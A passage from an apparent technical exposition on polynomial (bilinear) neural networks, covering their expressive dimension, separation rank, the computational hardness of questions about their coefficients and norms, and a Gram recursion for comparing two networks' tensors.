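The one-to-one match between polynomials and symmetric tensors also fails on one-hot inputs, because $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ have different tensors but are equal on every such input. Two networks can therefore give identical scores for all 12,769 pairs and still have different full tensors. An analyst who cares only about valid tokens should reduce both networks before comparing them.

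The reduced table is practical only for short inputs or tiny vocabularies. With 4,096 tokens and 512 positions, it would need about $10^{1850}$ entries per output, far more than the count based on degree. Combining the two arguments gives a much smaller table. Each term in the two-layer attention model involves at most seven positions, so the table only has to list all combinations of tokens at the last position and six others, for every choice of those six. This takes about $5\times10^{38}$ numbers, compared with $6\times10^{102}$ for an unrestricted polynomial of the same degree. The smaller table is still too large to store, but the difference shows how much a count based on degree alone can overestimate the size.

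### How much of the coefficient space the weights can reach

A network with a million weights can't set a billion coefficients independently. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, made this precise by measuring the dimension of the set of polynomials that an architecture can compute. This is the number of independent directions in which the function can change as the weights vary. Their networks raise every hidden value to a fixed power $r$ between weight matrices and have no biases or residual connections. The case $r = 2$ is close to a bilinear layer, since

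$$ab = \tfrac14\big[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\big]$$

lets two squaring units do the work of one bilinear unit.

One of their examples has two inputs, two squaring hidden units and three outputs. It has 10 weights, and its three quadratic outputs have 9 coefficients in total, but the set of functions it can represent has dimension only 8. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and dividing the weights out of it by four leaves the function unchanged, so each of the two hidden units reduces the dimension by one from 10. The dimension is also one less than the number of coefficients because all three outputs are linear combinations of the same two squares. They are therefore linearly dependent, and the determinant of their 3×3 table of coefficients is zero.

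The dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, and at most the number of coefficients. Kileel and colleagues showed that networks reach the smaller of these two limits when $r$ is high enough, if an algebraic conjecture holds. Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024), and showed that networks whose layers all have equal width reach the limit for every power from 2 up. Networks with unequal widths can fall short. With three inputs, two squaring units and one output, the limit is 6 but the dimension is 5, because some rotations that mix the two hidden units also leave a sum of squares unchanged.

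For twelve 256×256 matrices with squaring between them, the result gives a dimension of 783,616, compared with 786,432 weights. The polynomials have degree 2,048 and about $10^{349}$ coefficients. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (2025) recommends this dimension as a sharper measure of capacity than the number of weights, although here the two differ by less than half a percent.

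The reachable set can have full dimension in the coefficient space when there are very few inputs. For two inputs and one output, Kileel and colleagues found that hidden layers of at most 8 units are enough at degree 256, where a polynomial has only 257 coefficients. With $d_0$ inputs, one hidden layer of width $2d_0 - 2$ rules out full dimension once the network is deep enough, no matter how wide the others are.

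The low dimension makes exact analysis tractable but also complicates it. The coefficients of a trained network depend on each other so heavily that the weights always give a short description of them. For the same reason, changing a few coefficients by hand will usually produce a polynomial that no network of that shape can compute. Deleting small coefficients from the full tensor may therefore destroy the compact form that made the tensor manageable.

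### Width limits what extra depth can do

Levine and colleagues used the separation rank to measure how strongly one part of a text affects the way the network uses another part, which neither degree nor dimension measures. For tokens divided into two halves, $A$ and $B$, the separation rank is the smallest number of products $g(A)\,g'(B)$ that add up to the function. For instance, if $x_1$ belongs to $A$ and $x_2$ to $B$, the term $x_1^{50}x_2^{50}$ has degree 100 and separation rank 1, while $x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2^2$ has degree 4 and separation rank 2.

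They analysed stacks of linear attention with no softmax, normalisation or ReLU, so the networks are polynomials of degree $3^L$. For almost all weights, they found two regimes, depending on the width $d$:

- With fewer than $\log_3 d$ layers, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly in proportion to $3^L$, just as the degree does.
- With more than $\log_3 d$ layers, the logarithm of the separation rank lies between about $dL/2$ and $2dL$, apart from smaller corrections, so it grows only linearly with depth.

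At width 256, the change comes at about five layers. Going from 6 to 12 layers raises the degree from 729 to 531,441, a factor of 729, but only about doubles the bounds on the logarithm of the separation rank. Most of the added degree does not help the network relate one half of the text to the other.

To see whether real transformers have such a threshold, Levine and colleagues trained ordinary ones, softmax included, with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. At equal parameter count, a deeper network did better than a shallower one only when both were wide enough. The width needed for this grew exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, and an exponential curve fitted the measurements with $R^2 = 0.998$. But the natural logarithm of the fitted width rises by only 0.056 per layer, while the threshold $d = 3^L$ would make it rise by 1.1. The experiments therefore support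 an exponential relation, but not the use of $\log_3 d$ to estimate where the threshold lies.

A small vocabulary tightens the limit further. According to *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), the limit in the deep regime depends on the smaller of the width and the rank of the embedding matrix. A network for addition modulo 113 has an embedding of rank at most 113 per position, so widening the network beyond 113 adds little by this measure.

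In the shallow regime, degree is a better guide. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Transformer Vs. MLP-Mixer*, compared linear attention with MLP-mixers, which combine positions using fixed weight matrices instead of attention scores. An attention layer has degree 3, while a mixer layer has degree 2 with the squaring activation they used. As the parameter budget grows, the ratio between the logarithms of the two separation ranks grows at least as fast as $(3/2)^L$, the ratio of the degrees. By their estimate, a mixer needs at least 1.58 layers to match each attention layer. This number is $\log_2 3$, the number of squarings needed to reach degree 3.

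### What trained networks do with their degree

In *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) tested polynomial transformers on a task where the required degree is known. Each prompt uses a different random polynomial $f$. It contains examples $(x_i, f(x_i))$ and a new point $x_{\text{query}}$, and the network must work out $f$ from the prompt to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$.

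They proved that linear attention alone can't do this when $f$ is nonlinear. With any number of layers $L$, its expected error is at least that of the best linear predictor, even though the network is a polynomial of degree $3^L$ in the prompt. This is because the mask in their setup stops other positions from attending to the query, so each layer multiplies the query's vector by a matrix that depends only on the examples. The output therefore has high degree in the examples and degree 1 in the query, but the task requires degree 2 or more in the query.

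A bilinear MLP layer can supply the missing products by computing all the squares and pairwise products of the $d$ input variables. The attention layer after it can then fit $f$ by linear regression on those features, provided the vectors are wide enough to hold them. A quadratic in $d$ variables needs $\binom{d+2}{2}$ features, including the constant and linear ones, and Sun and colleagues proved that the error of a single block is at least the number of features that don't fit. With four variables there are 15 features, so a block of width 12 has an error of at least 3, even though its degree is high enough.

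Extra depth gets around this limit. In their construction, each block computes some of the features, updates the prediction and frees the space for the next block. They trained networks of width 12 on prompts with 200 examples, using quadratics in three variables (10 features) and in four (15 features). In both cases the bilinear transformers had far lower error than a six-layer linear-attention network, and their error fell with more blocks. The networks learned the four-variable quadratics even though the 15 features could not all fit at once.

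Another experiment tested whether the networks build higher-degree terms by composing layers. The targets were cubics in four variables with 10 of the 35 possible terms, and the networks had ten layers (five bilinear and five attention). The researchers compared unrestricted networks with ones where they set weights to zero so that each bilinear layer could read only the original inputs, not the features computed by earlier bilinear layers. The restricted version could still learn the quadratic part, but its error was much higher than the unrestricted version's, as expected if the networks form cubic terms by multiplying a stored product by another input.

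By the degree rule, the unrestricted network has degree $6^5 = 7{,}776$ in the whole prompt and $2^5 = 32$ in the query, but the task only needs degree 3 there. The experiments measured prediction error, not coefficients, so they don't show whether training made the coefficients of the terms of degree 4 to 32 small or only made those terms add little error on typical inputs.

Dooms and colleagues examined the coefficients of a three-layer bilinear classifier for house-number digits, whose degree can be as high as 8. After they rotated the connections between layers into their most important directions, products with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the norm of the tensors in the first two layers. These products are linear terms, so those layers mostly add features together, and most of the multiplication happens in the last layer. This makes the network closer to a quadratic than to a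 polynomial of degree 8. When they traced the last layer's most important directions back to the pixels through the linear terms alone, they got recognisable digits, which suggests that the quadratic approximation keeps much of what the network learned. But that 90% share of the norm doesn't bound the error on any given image, because the remaining products pass through later multiplications that can amplify them.

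## Deciding which questions have an exact answer at reasonable cost

Two questions about the same network can require vastly different amounts of computation. A few forward passes are enough to test whether two deep networks compute the same polynomial, but finding a single coefficient of either network's polynomial can take more steps than any computer could perform.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a quick check can confirm a yes, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy the formula.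 NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in #P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem.

### Evaluating a network exactly

Computing the output for one input takes one forward pass, but in exact arithmetic the numbers get longer at each layer. Multiplying two integers adds their lengths, so each bilinear layer roughly doubles the number of digits. At degree $10^{12}$, the output would have trillions of digits. *Monomials in arithmetic circuits* (Fournier, Malod and Mengel, 2011) points out that repeated squaring can make even evaluation intractable for this reason.

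Working modulo a prime $p$ prevents numbers from getting longer than $p$ itself, because each step keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. A stored weight is an integer times a power of two, so it has an exact remainder modulo any odd prime.

### Testing whether two networks are the same polynomial

Subtract one network's output from the other's and call the result $P$. The networks compute the same polynomial exactly when $P$ is the zero polynomial. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this easy to test. Suppose $P$ is nonzero with total degree at most $D$, and $S$ is a finite set of numbers from the field in use. If each input is an independent, uniformly random element of $S$, then

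$$\Pr[P(a) = 0] \le \frac{D}{|S|}.$$

With one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) describes the general proof as an induction on the number of variables.

The test runs both networks on the same random input. If the outputs differ, the polynomials differ. Two different polynomials can still give equal outputs by coincidence, with probability at most $D/|S|$. For twelve-block networks of total degree $D = 10^{12}$ and arithmetic modulo a prime above $2^{60}$, that probability is less than one in a million.

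The prime should be random too, because a fixed one might divide every coefficient of a nonzero $P$. A nonzero coefficient with $B$ binary digits has fewer than $B/60$ prime factors above $2^{60}$, and there are about $2.7\times10^{16}$ primes between $2^{60}$ and $2^{61}$. For twelve blocks with 100-bit weights, $B$ is roughly $3\times10^{14}$, so a random prime from this range divides the coefficient with probability at most about 1 in 5,000. Three repetitions with new primes and new inputs bring the total risk below $10^{-11}$.

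No one knows how to do identity testing efficiently without randomness. *Constant-Depth Arithmetic Circuits for Linear Algebra Problems* (2024) calls it the field's central example of a problem where randomness seems to help.

Floating-point arithmetic weakens the guarantee. Two copies of a network with their hidden units in a different order add the same numbers in a different sequence, so their outputs can differ slightly and the test needs a tolerance. But the lemma doesn't limit how often $P$ is small, only how often it is exactly zero. Suppose two networks differ by the single term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{20}$. For random inputs between −1 and 1, this term is typically about $e^{-20}$, or $2\times10^{-9}$. Rounding usually removes it when it is added to an output near 1 in single precision, although the term equals 1 when all twenty inputs are 1. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime,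 the two networks are almost certain to give different outputs on a single random input.

The lemma also assumes that inputs can take any value in $S$, while a language model's real inputs are one-hot vectors. Testing whether two networks agree on every valid token sequence is much harder, which can be shown by building a network from a logical formula. Take a formula that joins clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" with "and", using 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial $1-(1-x)(1-y)z$ equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. Two bilinear layers can compute every clause, and $\log_2 m$ more can multiply $m$ clauses together, so the network outputs 1 for assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for all others. Deciding whether it outputs 0 on every valid input would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. If there is exactly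 one solution, the network behaves like one with a backdoor triggered by a single token sequence.

### Inner products, before full symmetrisation

With the Gram recursion, the inner product of two full tensors also takes little compute, as long as each tensor keeps the tree structure it gets from its layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity between two fully symmetrised tensors equals 1 exactly when their functions agree up to a positive factor. For deep networks, however, they symmetrise each layer separately, because permuting all the input indices would destroy the tree.

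Two networks that compute the same polynomial can have a layerwise similarity of 0. For example, one network can compute $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, each with two bilinear layers. After layerwise symmetrisation, the first tensor has nonzero entries only where inputs 1 and 2 fill one pair of neighbouring positions and 3 and 4 fill the other. In the second, the pairs are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. No entry is nonzero in both tensors, so their inner product is 0. A layerwise similarity of 1 still proves that the functions match, but a lower value doesn't prove that they differ.

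### Why one coefficient can be out of reach

The simplest hard case is a product of $n$ linear forms,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}x_j\Big).$$

If $n$ is a power of two, $\log_2 n$ bilinear layers can compute the product of the $n$ forms. The first layer has $n/2$ hidden units, each of which multiplies two of the forms. The second multiplies those products in pairs, and so on until one number is left. The whole network has only $n-1$ hidden units. For other values of $n$, extra forms equal to the constant 1 can bring the number of forms up to the next power of two.

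With two forms,

$$(ax_1+bx_2)(cx_1+dx_2) = ac\,x_1^2 + (ad+bc)\,x_1x_2 + bd\,x_2^2.$$

The coefficient on $x_1x_2$ is $ad+bc$. This is the permanent of the weight matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant $ad-bc$ but with no minus signs. In general, a term contributes to $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ only if it takes a different variable from each bracket. Every such choice is a permutation $\sigma$, which takes $x_{\sigma(i)}$ from bracket $i$ and contributes the product of the weights it passes through. Adding up all $n!$ permutations gives

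$$\mathrm{Per}(A) = \sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}.$$

Fournier and colleagues credit this observation to Valiant, who proved in 1979 that the permanent is #P-hard even for matrices of zeros and ones. Only the arrangement into bilinear layers is derived here. An algorithm that could compute any coefficient of any such network in polynomial time could also be used to count the solutions of any logical formula in polynomial time.

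Settling for less than a coefficient's exact value doesn't make the problem much easier. Fournier and colleagues show that deciding whether one coefficient is zero is complete for C₌P, a class of problems about whether a count equals a given number. Counting the nonzero coefficients is in general harder still. *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (Grier and Schaeffer, 2016) proves that the permanent of a real orthogonal matrix is #P-hard to compute, even to approximate up to a factor. Orthogonal first-layer weights therefore don't make the problem easier.

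An exact answer is still possible for small $n$. One runs the network on all $2^n$ assignments of 0 or 1 to the inputs and adds the outputs, negating those with an odd number of zeros. Any term that lacks a variable cancels, which leaves the coefficient on $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$. This signed sum is Ryser's formula for the permanent. For two forms, it is $(a+b)(c+d)-ac-bd = ad+bc$. Twenty forms need about a million forward passes, and 64 forms need $1.8\times10^{19}$.

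The difficulty of computing a coefficient exactly depends on the degree of its term, not on the depth of the network. We can find the coefficient of a term of degree $k$ by setting all inputs outside the term to zero and carrying a short polynomial through the network in place of each number. Each polynomial only has to keep terms that divide the target, and there are at most $2^k$ of these. Multiplying two such polynomials takes at most $3^k$ ordinary multiplications, so by this derivation the total computation is at most about that of $3^k$ forward passes, however high the network's degree. For example, the coefficient of a product of four inputs takes at most about 81 times as much computation as a forward pass, even in a network of degree $10^{12}$.

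### The norm of the fully symmetrised tensor

Full symmetrisation leads to a permanent as well. Write the forms as vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The unsymmetrised tensor of their product is $v_1\otimes\cdots\otimes v_n$. Since symmetrisation is a projection, the squared norm of the symmetrised tensor $S$ is the inner product of the original tensor with its average over all orderings of the vectors:

$$\|S\|^2 = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i\cdot v_{\sigma(i)} = \frac{\mathrm{Per}(G)}{n!}, \qquad G_{ij} = v_i\cdot v_j.$$

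$G$ is the Gram matrix of the forms. The example from the first section, $(x_1+2x_2)(3x_1-x_2)$, has vectors $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Per}(G)}{2!} = \frac{51}{2} = 25.5.$$

The squares of the four entries of its symmetrised matrix, 3, 2.5, 2.5 and −2, also add up to 25.5. Without symmetrisation, the squared norm is $5\times10 = 50$.

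Gram matrices are always positive semidefinite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues, so the hardness of general permanents doesn't immediately apply. Grier and Schaeffer close this gap. They start with an $n\times n$ matrix $B$ of zeros and ones and build

$$\Lambda(x) = \begin{pmatrix} xI & B\\ B^\top & xI\end{pmatrix}.$$

The permanent of $\Lambda(x)$ is a polynomial of degree $2n$ in $x$, and it equals $\mathrm{Per}(B)^2$ at $x=0$. The matrix is positive definite for $x>2n$, so an algorithm that handles only positive definite matrices could compute the permanent at $2n$ such values of $x$, recover the polynomial and evaluate it at 0. Computing the exact permanent is therefore #P-hard for positive definite matrices too.

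One more derivation extends the result to networks with simple weights. For whole-number $x$, $\Lambda(x)$ is the Gram matrix of forms whose weights are all 0 or 1. Each off-diagonal 1 corresponds to an input that the two forms share, and inputs that belong to only one form bring the diagonal up to $x$. An exact polynomial-time algorithm for the norm of every fully symmetrised tree tensor would therefore solve every problem in #P. Computing the exact distance between two networks' polynomials is hard in general, although it is easy to decide whether the networks are equal.

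Approximation guarantees are weak as well. *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error factor is at most about $4.84^n$. Meiburg (2021), in *Inapproximability of Positive Semidefinite Permanents and Quantum State Tomography*, showed that approximating these permanents within some constant factor is NP-hard. Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices*, extended the hardness result to a factor of $e^{(\gamma-\varepsilon)n}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. *Optimal $e^{(\gamma+o(1))n}$-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) claims an algorithm that matches this bound. The factor is about $1.78^n$, so for 64 forms the squared norm could be off by a factor of $10^{16}$.

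### Finding the input that maximises an output

Scaling up the input of a polynomial can make its output grow without limit, so the usual question is which input of length 1 gives the largest output. For one bilinear layer without biases, the output is $x^\top Sx$, and its maximum over these inputs is the largest eigenvalue of $S$, which is 4.04 in the running example. Standard algorithms find this eigenvalue in about $d^3$ steps when the input has $d$ coordinates.

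Two layers produce a polynomial of degree 4, and the problem becomes NP-hard. The proof in Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, uses cliques, which are groups of vertices in a graph where every two are joined by an edge. For a graph whose largest clique has $\omega$ vertices, a theorem of Motzkin and Straus from 1965 gives

$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\; 2\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} u_i^2u_j^2 = 1-\frac1\omega,$$

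where $E$ is the set of edges. By derivation, two bilinear layers with $d$ hidden units each can compute this function for a graph with $d$ vertices. The first layer squares the inputs, and the second multiplies each square by the sum of its neighbours' squares. Take a triangle with a fourth vertex attached to one corner. The largest clique is the triangle, and the maximum is $2/3$, with a third of the squared length on each of its corners. Finding the exact maximum for every such network would reveal the largest clique in any graph, a classic NP-hard problem.

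A rough answer is easy in this example, since any graph with at least one edge gives a maximum between 0.5 and 1. It is hard to compute the maximum precisely enough to distinguish similar clique sizes. For example, largest cliques of 20 and 21 vertices give 0.950 and 0.952.

A related problem is proving that one logit is never lower than another on any input, which requires showing that their difference is never negative. For one bilinear layer, the difference is a quadratic form in the lifted input, and the eigenvalues of its matrix show whether it can be negative. Hillar and Lim show that deciding this for polynomials of degree 4 is NP-hard.

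### Tensor rank and networks with cycles

The rank of a third-order tensor is the smallest number of terms of the form $a\otimes b\otimes c$ that add up to it. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer supplies one such term, so the rank is the smallest number of hidden units that reproduces the layer's unsymmetrised tensor. Matrix rank is easy to compute, but Hillar and Lim extend a proof by Håstad to show that computing tensor rank is NP-hard over the real and complex numbers. The proof turns a Boolean formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a tensor whose rank is at most $4n+2m$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Finding the smallest layer that computes the same function is a separate problem, because the function determines only the symmetrised tensor.

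Finding the best approximation of the tensor with a single term is also NP-hard, and with more terms a best approximation may not exist. For example, no real 2×2×2 tensor of rank 3 has a closest rank-2 tensor, because for every rank-2 tensor there is another that is closer.

The computation needed to contract a general tensor network depends on the graph that joins its small tensors. In *Simulating quantum computation by contracting tensor networks*, Markov and Shi relate the two through treewidth, a number that is low for graphs close to a tree. They prove that a classical computer can simulate a quantum circuit with $T$ gates and treewidth $w$ in $T^{O(1)}e^{O(w)}$ steps, which is polynomial in $T$ if $w$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$.

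The exponential growth comes from the intermediate tensors that contraction creates. These can stay small in a tree, but in a graph with many cycles, every order of contraction eventually leaves a tensor with many open indices. With bonds of dimension 256, a tensor with three open indices has about 17 million entries, and one with ten has about $10^{24}$. Bilinear attention can create cycles because its two scores share the same pair of positions. A few cycles are manageable if the treewidth stays low.

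### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness result rules out an algorithm that works for every network, including those built to encode logical formulas or cliques. None of these proofs assumes anything about training, so they leave open whether networks trained on images or text are among the hard cases.

Some kinds of structure make the problems easier. If no entry of a matrix is negative, a randomised algorithm by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda approximates its permanent to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. Low rank also helps. If $n$ forms depend on only three combinations of the inputs, a change of coordinates turns their product into a polynomial in three variables. For 64 forms, this polynomial has at most 2,145 coefficients, few enough to write them all out and compute the norm exactly. Trained weights rarely have exactly low rank, so this method usually requires a low-rank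 approximation of them first.

Hillar and Lim stress that NP-hardness describes what happens as a problem grows, while many applications have a small, fixed size. Their example is degree-4 polynomials in three variables, for which a tractable method can decide whether the polynomial is ever negative. Similarly, computing the permanent for a single product of 25 forms, which matches the degree of two bilinear attention layers, takes only about 34 million evaluations. But a real network adds up many such products, and computing its squared norm requires a permanent for every pair of them. An exact answer to one of the hard questions is still credible for a particular network if the analysis identifies the structure or small size that made it possible.

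The table lists the costs for networks with width $d$, degree $n$, $T$ token positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. An asterisk marks an entry that relies on one of the derivations above.

| Question | Exact method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output for this input? | Forward pass, modulo a prime if it must be exact | One pass |
| Are two networks the same polynomial? | Random inputs modulo random primes | A few passes, with a tiny known risk of error |
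| Do they agree on all valid token sequences? | Try every sequence | $V^T$ passes; NP-hard* |
| What is the inner product of two unsymmetrised tree tensors? | Gram recursion | Polynomial in width, linear in depth |
| What is the coefficient of a term of degree $k$? | Carry partial coefficients through the network | About $3^k$ passes*; #P-hard as $k$ grows |
| What is the norm of the fully symmetrised tensor? | One permanent for each pair of products | About $2^n$ evaluations per permanent; #P-hard* |
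| What is the largest output of one bilinear layer on the unit sphere? | Largest eigenvalue | About $d^3$ steps |
| What is the largest output of two bilinear layers on the unit sphere? | Solve a system of polynomial equations | Exponential in $d$ for known methods; NP-hard* |
| What is the rank of a layer's third-order tensor? | Solve polynomial equations for each candidate rank | Exponential for known methods; NP-hard |
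| What does a tensor network with cycles contract to? | Contract in a good order | Exponential in treewidth |

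## Computing with the whole network without writing out its tensor

The Gram recursion computes the inner product of two full tensors directly from the weight matrices. It starts by treating each network as a tree.

### Unrolling the layers into a tree

In a forward pass, each layer runs once and the next layer uses its output twice, once in the left bracket and once in the right. Unrolling the network means drawing a separate copy of the earlier layer for each use. An unrolled three-layer network has one copy of the third layer at the top, two of the second, four of the first, and eight of the input at the bottom. Dooms and colleagues call the step that duplicates a vector a cloning operator. It is the only nonlinear step in the network, so if the eight inputs were unrelated vectors, the output would be linear in each of them.

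Unrolling a twelve-layer network produces 4,095 copies of its layers, but only the twelve distinct layers need to be stored. Bilinear attention can be unrolled the same way, with five branches below each copy instead of two.

### Why a flat list of terms is so much longer

A single bilinear layer with $r$ hidden units is a flat sum of $r$ rank-one terms, one per unit. A flat sum can also represent a deeper network's full tensor, but the number of terms grows quickly.

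With two layers of $r$ units each, expanding the brackets gives one product for every choice of a second-layer unit and two first-layer units, or $r^3$ products in total (about $10^9$ for $r = 1{,}024$). Products with the same two first-layer units differ only in their output vectors, so adding those vectors merges the products into one term. This leaves $r^2$ terms, about a million.

In general, no shorter flat sum exists. Suppose the rows of the first layer's $L$ are linearly independent, and so are those of its $R$. Let $M$ be the full tensor written as a matrix, with rows indexed by the first and third input indices and columns by all the remaining indices. For almost all second-layer weights, $M$ has rank $r^2$, and a flat sum with fewer than $r^2$ terms would give it a lower rank.

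If the input, hidden and output vectors also have 1,024 entries each, the two layers have 6.3 million weights, while the merged flat sum contains 5.4 billion numbers. For $L$ layers the merged sum has $r^{2^{L-1}}$ terms, which is about $10^{12}$ for three layers and $10^{24}$ for four. Each extra layer adds only three matrices to the tree.

### The Gram recursion

Take two networks $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ with the same number of bilinear layers. The inner product of their full tensors, $\langle A, B\rangle$, is the sum of the products of matching entries. It can be computed cheaply because the inner product of two rank-one tensors splits into ordinary dot products:

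$$\langle u\otimes v,\; u'\otimes v'\rangle = (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v').$$

The recursion carries a Gram matrix $G$ up the tree. After layer $i$, its entry $(a,b)$ is the inner product of two tensors, the one that computes hidden coordinate $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ and the one that computes hidden coordinate $b$ in $\mathcal{B}$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give these steps for bilinear layers:

1. Start with $G = I$, because two input coordinates have inner product 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ.
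2. Form four matrix products from the layer's weights in the two networks:
$$P_{LL} = L_A G L_B^\top,\quad P_{RR} = R_A G R_B^\top,\quad P_{LR} = L_A G R_B^\top,\quad P_{RL} = R_A G L_B^\top.$$
3. Form two elementwise products, $E_\parallel = P_{LL}\odot P_{RR}$ and $E_\times = P_{LR}\odot P_{RL}$.
4. Multiply by the output matrices to get the next Gram matrix, $G \leftarrow \tfrac12 D_A(E_\parallel + E_\times)D_B^\top$.
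5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The trace of the last $G$ is the inner product.

$E_\parallel$ matches left brackets with left and right with right, while $E_\times$ matches each left bracket with the other network's right bracket. Averaging the two has the same effect as symmetrising the layer. The paper's version leaves out the factor $\tfrac12$, which multiplies every inner product between $L$-layer networks by $2^{2^L-1}$. This makes no difference to the similarity score,

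$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}) = \frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle\langle B,B\rangle}},$$

because the same factor appears above and below the line. It does matter to anyone who wants the norm itself.

A linear step, such as an embedding $W$, replaces $G$ with $W_A G W_B^\top$. Biases and residual connections enter through the lifted input and the extra hidden units described earlier. The recursion can compare separately trained networks because its result doesn't depend on either network's choice of hidden coordinates. Replacing $D$ with $UD$ and multiplying the next layer's $L$ and $R$ by $U^{-1}$ produces changes that cancel in step 2.

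Each diagonal entry of the last $G$ is the inner product for a single output, so one run also compares the networks on each logit separately. The inner product with a difference between two networks is $\langle A, B-C\rangle = \langle A,B\rangle - \langle A,C\rangle$. If $B$ and $C$ are two checkpoints of one model, this measures how much of the change between them lies in the direction of $A$.

Starting the recursion from the identity matrix gives every input coordinate equal weight, so in a language model with one-hot inputs, a rare token counts as much as a common one. Replacing the identity with a diagonal matrix of token frequencies would weight tokens by how often they occur, and the rest of the recursion would stay the same.

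To find the cost, let $G$ be $h\times h$ and let each layer have $r$ hidden units. Computing $L_AG$ and $R_AG$ takes $rh^2$ multiplications each, and completing the four products takes $r^2h$ each. The final step adds $r^2h + rh^2$. Each layer therefore needs about

$$3rh^2 + 5r^2h$$

multiplications, plus a few multiples of $r^2$ for the elementwise products. For $h = 256$ and $r = 1{,}024$ this is about 1.5 billion, a fraction of a second's work on a modern GPU. A similarity score needs three runs, one for the inner product and two for the norms. The three separate matrices are also what keeps the cost low. Dooms and colleagues treat each layer as a dense third-order tensor in a related algorithm, which takes on the order of $h^4$ steps per layer and $h^3$ memory.

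### A two-layer example by hand

Let $\mathcal{A}$ compute $(x_1+2x_2)(3x_1-x_2)$, the running example, and square it in a second layer. Let $\mathcal{B}$ compute $(x_1+2x_2)\,x_1$ and square that. Each layer has one hidden unit, so the four products are single numbers. In the first layer,

$$P_{LL} = (1,2)\cdot(1,2) = 5,\qquad P_{RR} = (3,-1)\cdot(1,0) = 3,$$
$$P_{LR} = (1,2)\cdot(1,0) = 1,\qquad P_{RL} = (3,-1)\cdot(1,2) = 1,$$

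which gives $G = \tfrac12(5\cdot3 + 1\cdot1) = 8$. The symmetrised matrices of the two quadratics are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2.5\\2.5&-2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and their inner product is indeed $3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8$. All weights in the second layer are 1, so all four products equal 8 and $G = \tfrac12(64+64) = 64$. The same procedure gives $25.5^2 = 650.25$ for $\langle A,A\rangle$ and $3^2 = 9$ for $\langle B,B\rangle$. The similarity is $64/\sqrt{650.25\times9} \approx 0.84$.

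The similarity was 0.91 after the first layer, and the second layer squared it. If later layers kept squaring it, the similarity would be about $10^{-20}$ after ten layers. Even a first-layer similarity of 0.999 would fall to 0.60. Residual networks also contain terms with fewer factors, whose similarity falls less, but scores from networks of different depths still aren't directly comparable.

The numbers also get squared at each layer. By the tenth layer, $\langle A,A\rangle$ would be about $10^{720}$, far beyond the largest double-precision number. An implementation for deep networks can avoid this overflow by dividing each $G$ by its largest entry and keeping track of the logarithm of the factor removed.

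### The same function can have two different trees

Symmetrising layer by layer averages over only the permutations that preserve the tree. A two-layer network's tensor has four input indices, which can be permuted in 24 ways. Eight of these preserve the tree, and they come from swapping the indices within either pair and exchanging the pairs. With three layers, 128 of the 40,320 permutations preserve it. Averaging over the others too would mix indices from different branches, and the norm would again be the #P-hard one from the previous section.

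The previous section also gave an example in four variables of two equal functions with a layerwise similarity of 0. Two variables are enough for this, and the recursion is then short enough to follow by hand. Let $\mathcal{A}$ compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second. Let $\mathcal{B}$ compute $x_1x_2$ and then square it. Both networks output $x_1^2x_2^2$. In the first layer, $L_A$ and $R_A$ are the 2×2 identity, $L_B = (1,0)$ and $R_B = (0,1)$, so

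$$P_{LL} = P_{RL} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{RR} = P_{LR} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both elementwise products are zero, so $G$ is zero after the first layer and stays zero.

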